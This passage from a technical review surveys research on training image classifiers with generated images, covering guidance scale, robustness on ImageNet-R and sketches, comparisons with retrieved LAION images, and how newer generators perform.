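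That comparison somewhat understates the value of the largest generated set. The curve flattened beyond 4 million images, and the team suspected that their network, ViT-B, was too small to benefit from more. A larger transformer's results stayed close to the line up to 8 million.

Accuracy depended heavily on the generator's guidance scale and prompts. Classifiers trained on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion pictures, with bare class names as prompts, reached 26.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at a guidance scale of 10 and 48.1 per cent at 1.5. Weaker guidance makes the pictures more varied, but when it was very weak they often failed to show the right object. This trade-off is much like the one between diversity and consistency in ordinary augmentation. The best prompts added captions of real ImageNet photographs and raised accuracy to 55.0 per cent, so that training set still drew on the real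 one.

Fan and colleagues attribute the shallow slope mainly to classes that the generators cannot depict properly, such as "tiger cat" and "vine snake". For some other classes, including "bighorn sheep", generated images were better for training than ImageNet's photographs.

Generated pictures did better in CLIP training. The team generated a second picture for every caption in a web collection, and at each step the program used either the real or the generated one, so the number of training steps stayed the same. These are accuracies on ImageNet without further training:

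| Captions | Real images | Generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 21.7 | 19.8 | 30.6 |
| 8 million | 34.2 | 29.0 | 40.7 |
| 64 million | 55.1 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| 128 million | 61.4 | 51.2 | 62.9 |
| 371 million | 66.8 | 55.7 | 66.6 |

Interpolating between the rows suggests that, with 4 million captions, adding the generated images helped roughly as much as having 1.6 times as many real captioned images. With 64 million, it helped roughly as much as having 1.15 times as many, and with 371 million it didn't help. Strong augmentation on CINIC-10 also helped less on larger datasets.

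### Renditions and sketches

Under some shifts, the classifiers trained on generated pictures beat those trained on photographs. These are Fan and colleagues' results with Stable Diffusion:

| Training images | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million real | 66.7 | 15.6 | 40.3 | 29.4 |
| 1 million generated from captions | 45.3 | 7.2 | 35.7 | 19.5 |
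| 1 million generated from 80 templates | 40.4 | 5.1 | 52.9 | 33.5 |
| 64 million generated from 80 templates | 49.6 | 11.5 | 69.3 | 44.7 |

The templates are standard phrases, written for CLIP, into which the program inserts the class name. Some specify a sketch or a rendition, so the training set contains drawings, which ImageNet mostly excludes. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, classifiers trained on the generated images did much worse than those trained on real ones.

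In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) added 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images made from these templates to the real ImageNet. Averaged over five kinds of network, effective robustness was 16.7 points on ImageNet-R and 14.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 2.3 on ObjectNet and 0.5 on ImageNetV2. Clean accuracy did not change.

They also compared different additions on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, each time doubling the training set:

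| Added to the real images | Clean | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7 | 28.4 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a …" | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a …" | 87.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 |
| Generator trained only on ImageNet | 86.7 | 27.9 | 55.0 | 46.1 |
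| DeepAugment | 86.7 | 45.2 | 67.2 | 44.9 |

Prompting the image generator for renditions gave most of the improvement on renditions, as expected if generated images help by resembling the test images. Prompting it only for photographs still gave nearly half of the improvement. Some of those images may not have looked like photographs, or the extra variety may itself have helped.

DeepAugment, which only distorts the existing photographs, gave about four fifths of Stable Diffusion's gain on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The two billion outside images used to train Stable Diffusion therefore added fairly little on these tests. The generator trained only on ImageNet came closer to Stable Diffusion than DeepAugment did on ObjectNet, but it did not help with sketches.

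Fine-tuning the generator can reduce or remove the robustness gained from generated images. When Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNet, as Azizi and colleagues had done with Imagen, a ResNeXt-50's gain on sketches fell from 15.1 points to 3.2, and its gain of 14.0 points on ImageNet-R became a loss of 0.7. Images that look more like ImageNet photographs are less useful for training a classifier to recognise drawings. The fine-tuned generator's images did not raise clean accuracy either, perhaps because Stable Diffusion was a weaker generator than Imagen.

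The paper's effective robustness figures for networks trained only on generated images are best ignored, because these networks were so inaccurate on ImageNet that a straight line fitted to ordinary classifiers no longer gave sensible predictions. A ResNeXt-50 trained this way scored 19.4 per cent on ObjectNet with an effective robustness of 49.9 points, which implies a predicted accuracy of about −30 per cent.

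### Retrieving real images instead

Generated images might improve a classifier because of the generation itself or only because they give it indirect access to the generator's training data. To test these explanations, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with real images taken directly from its training data, LAION-2B.

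Earlier researchers reported that a CLIP-like network trained on Stable Diffusion pictures of its test classes did better than CLIP trained on all of LAION-2B, even though Stable Diffusion had learned from the same collection. Geng and colleagues point out that the generated pictures were chosen for the task and the real images were not, so the comparison changed two things at once. They also appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. If generated pictures are more useful than the whole collection, that may be because they leave out irrelevant images, and a search of the collection can leave those out too.

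For each class, the team retrieved real images whose captions contained the class name, or whose CLIP representations were close to that of a description of the class. They removed copies of test images and kept the 30 per cent that best matched their labels. They filtered the generated images in the same way, then fine-tuned a CLIP network on either the retrieved images or the generated ones.

Earlier researchers had found the largest gains in identifying types of aircraft. On that task, CLIP's accuracy was 64.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 68.7 after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and 82.7 after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. CLIP had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images were not new to it. Across five tasks, generated images never beat an equal number of retrieved images, and generating more of them did not close the gap. On ImageNet, generated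 images sometimes lowered accuracy while retrieved images raised it. The team attributes the difference partly to blur and other artefacts in the generated images, and partly to errors in the details that distinguish classes.

Retrieved real images are the fairer baseline for claims about generation, but Azizi and colleagues did not use them. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding retrieved images beat adding generated ones on small parts of ImageNet and tied with them on the full dataset. The gains on drawings need the same check, because Fan and colleagues compared generated renditions with ImageNet photographs instead of real drawings from the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed how much such drawings help CLIP, but none of Geng and colleagues' five tasks included a test on drawings.

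Retrieving real images from a generator's training set is impossible when the set is private or proprietary, and impractical when it is too large to download. Stable Diffusion takes up about 5 gigabytes, while LAION-2B takes tens of terabytes. A generator might also combine things that never appear together in its training images, and a search of those images could not find such combinations. Geng and colleagues suggest generating them as a next step for improving generated training data.

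### Newer generators

Most of these experiments used generators from 2022, and later ones make much more convincing pictures. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether the newer generators also make better training sets. They compared thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. With each model, they generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those pictures and tested it on real photographs.

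With class names as prompts, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to be less accurate. Generators that followed prompts more faithfully also produced worse training images. The gap between generated images and real photographs has therefore not closed for these generators, and it has widened with simple prompts.

Detailed prompts helped. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. They call this a best case. It requires the real photographs that the generated ones are meant to replace.

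To find the cause of the gap between generated and real images, the researchers trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep the shapes in a picture but remove colour and texture, and others that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The gap was much smaller with depth maps, so the generators reproduce shape better than texture. The newer models' images also covered less of the variety in the real photographs, because they clustered around a narrow, attractive style. This may please people who want one good picture, but it is a drawback in a training set.

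The decline itself is more certain than its size. The team used a guidance scale of 2.0 throughout, but Fan and colleagues found that the best value differed between generators, so some of the newer models may have had unsuitable settings. The classifiers also trained only on generated pictures, so the experiment does not show whether the newer models' pictures would help when added to photographs, as Imagen's did.

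*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a neural network can still easily tell real images from generated ones, based on 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and counterparts generated from their captions. However, such differences do not necessarily matter to a classifier. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* also trained a network to separate real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones, but the two kinds overlapped considerably in the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.
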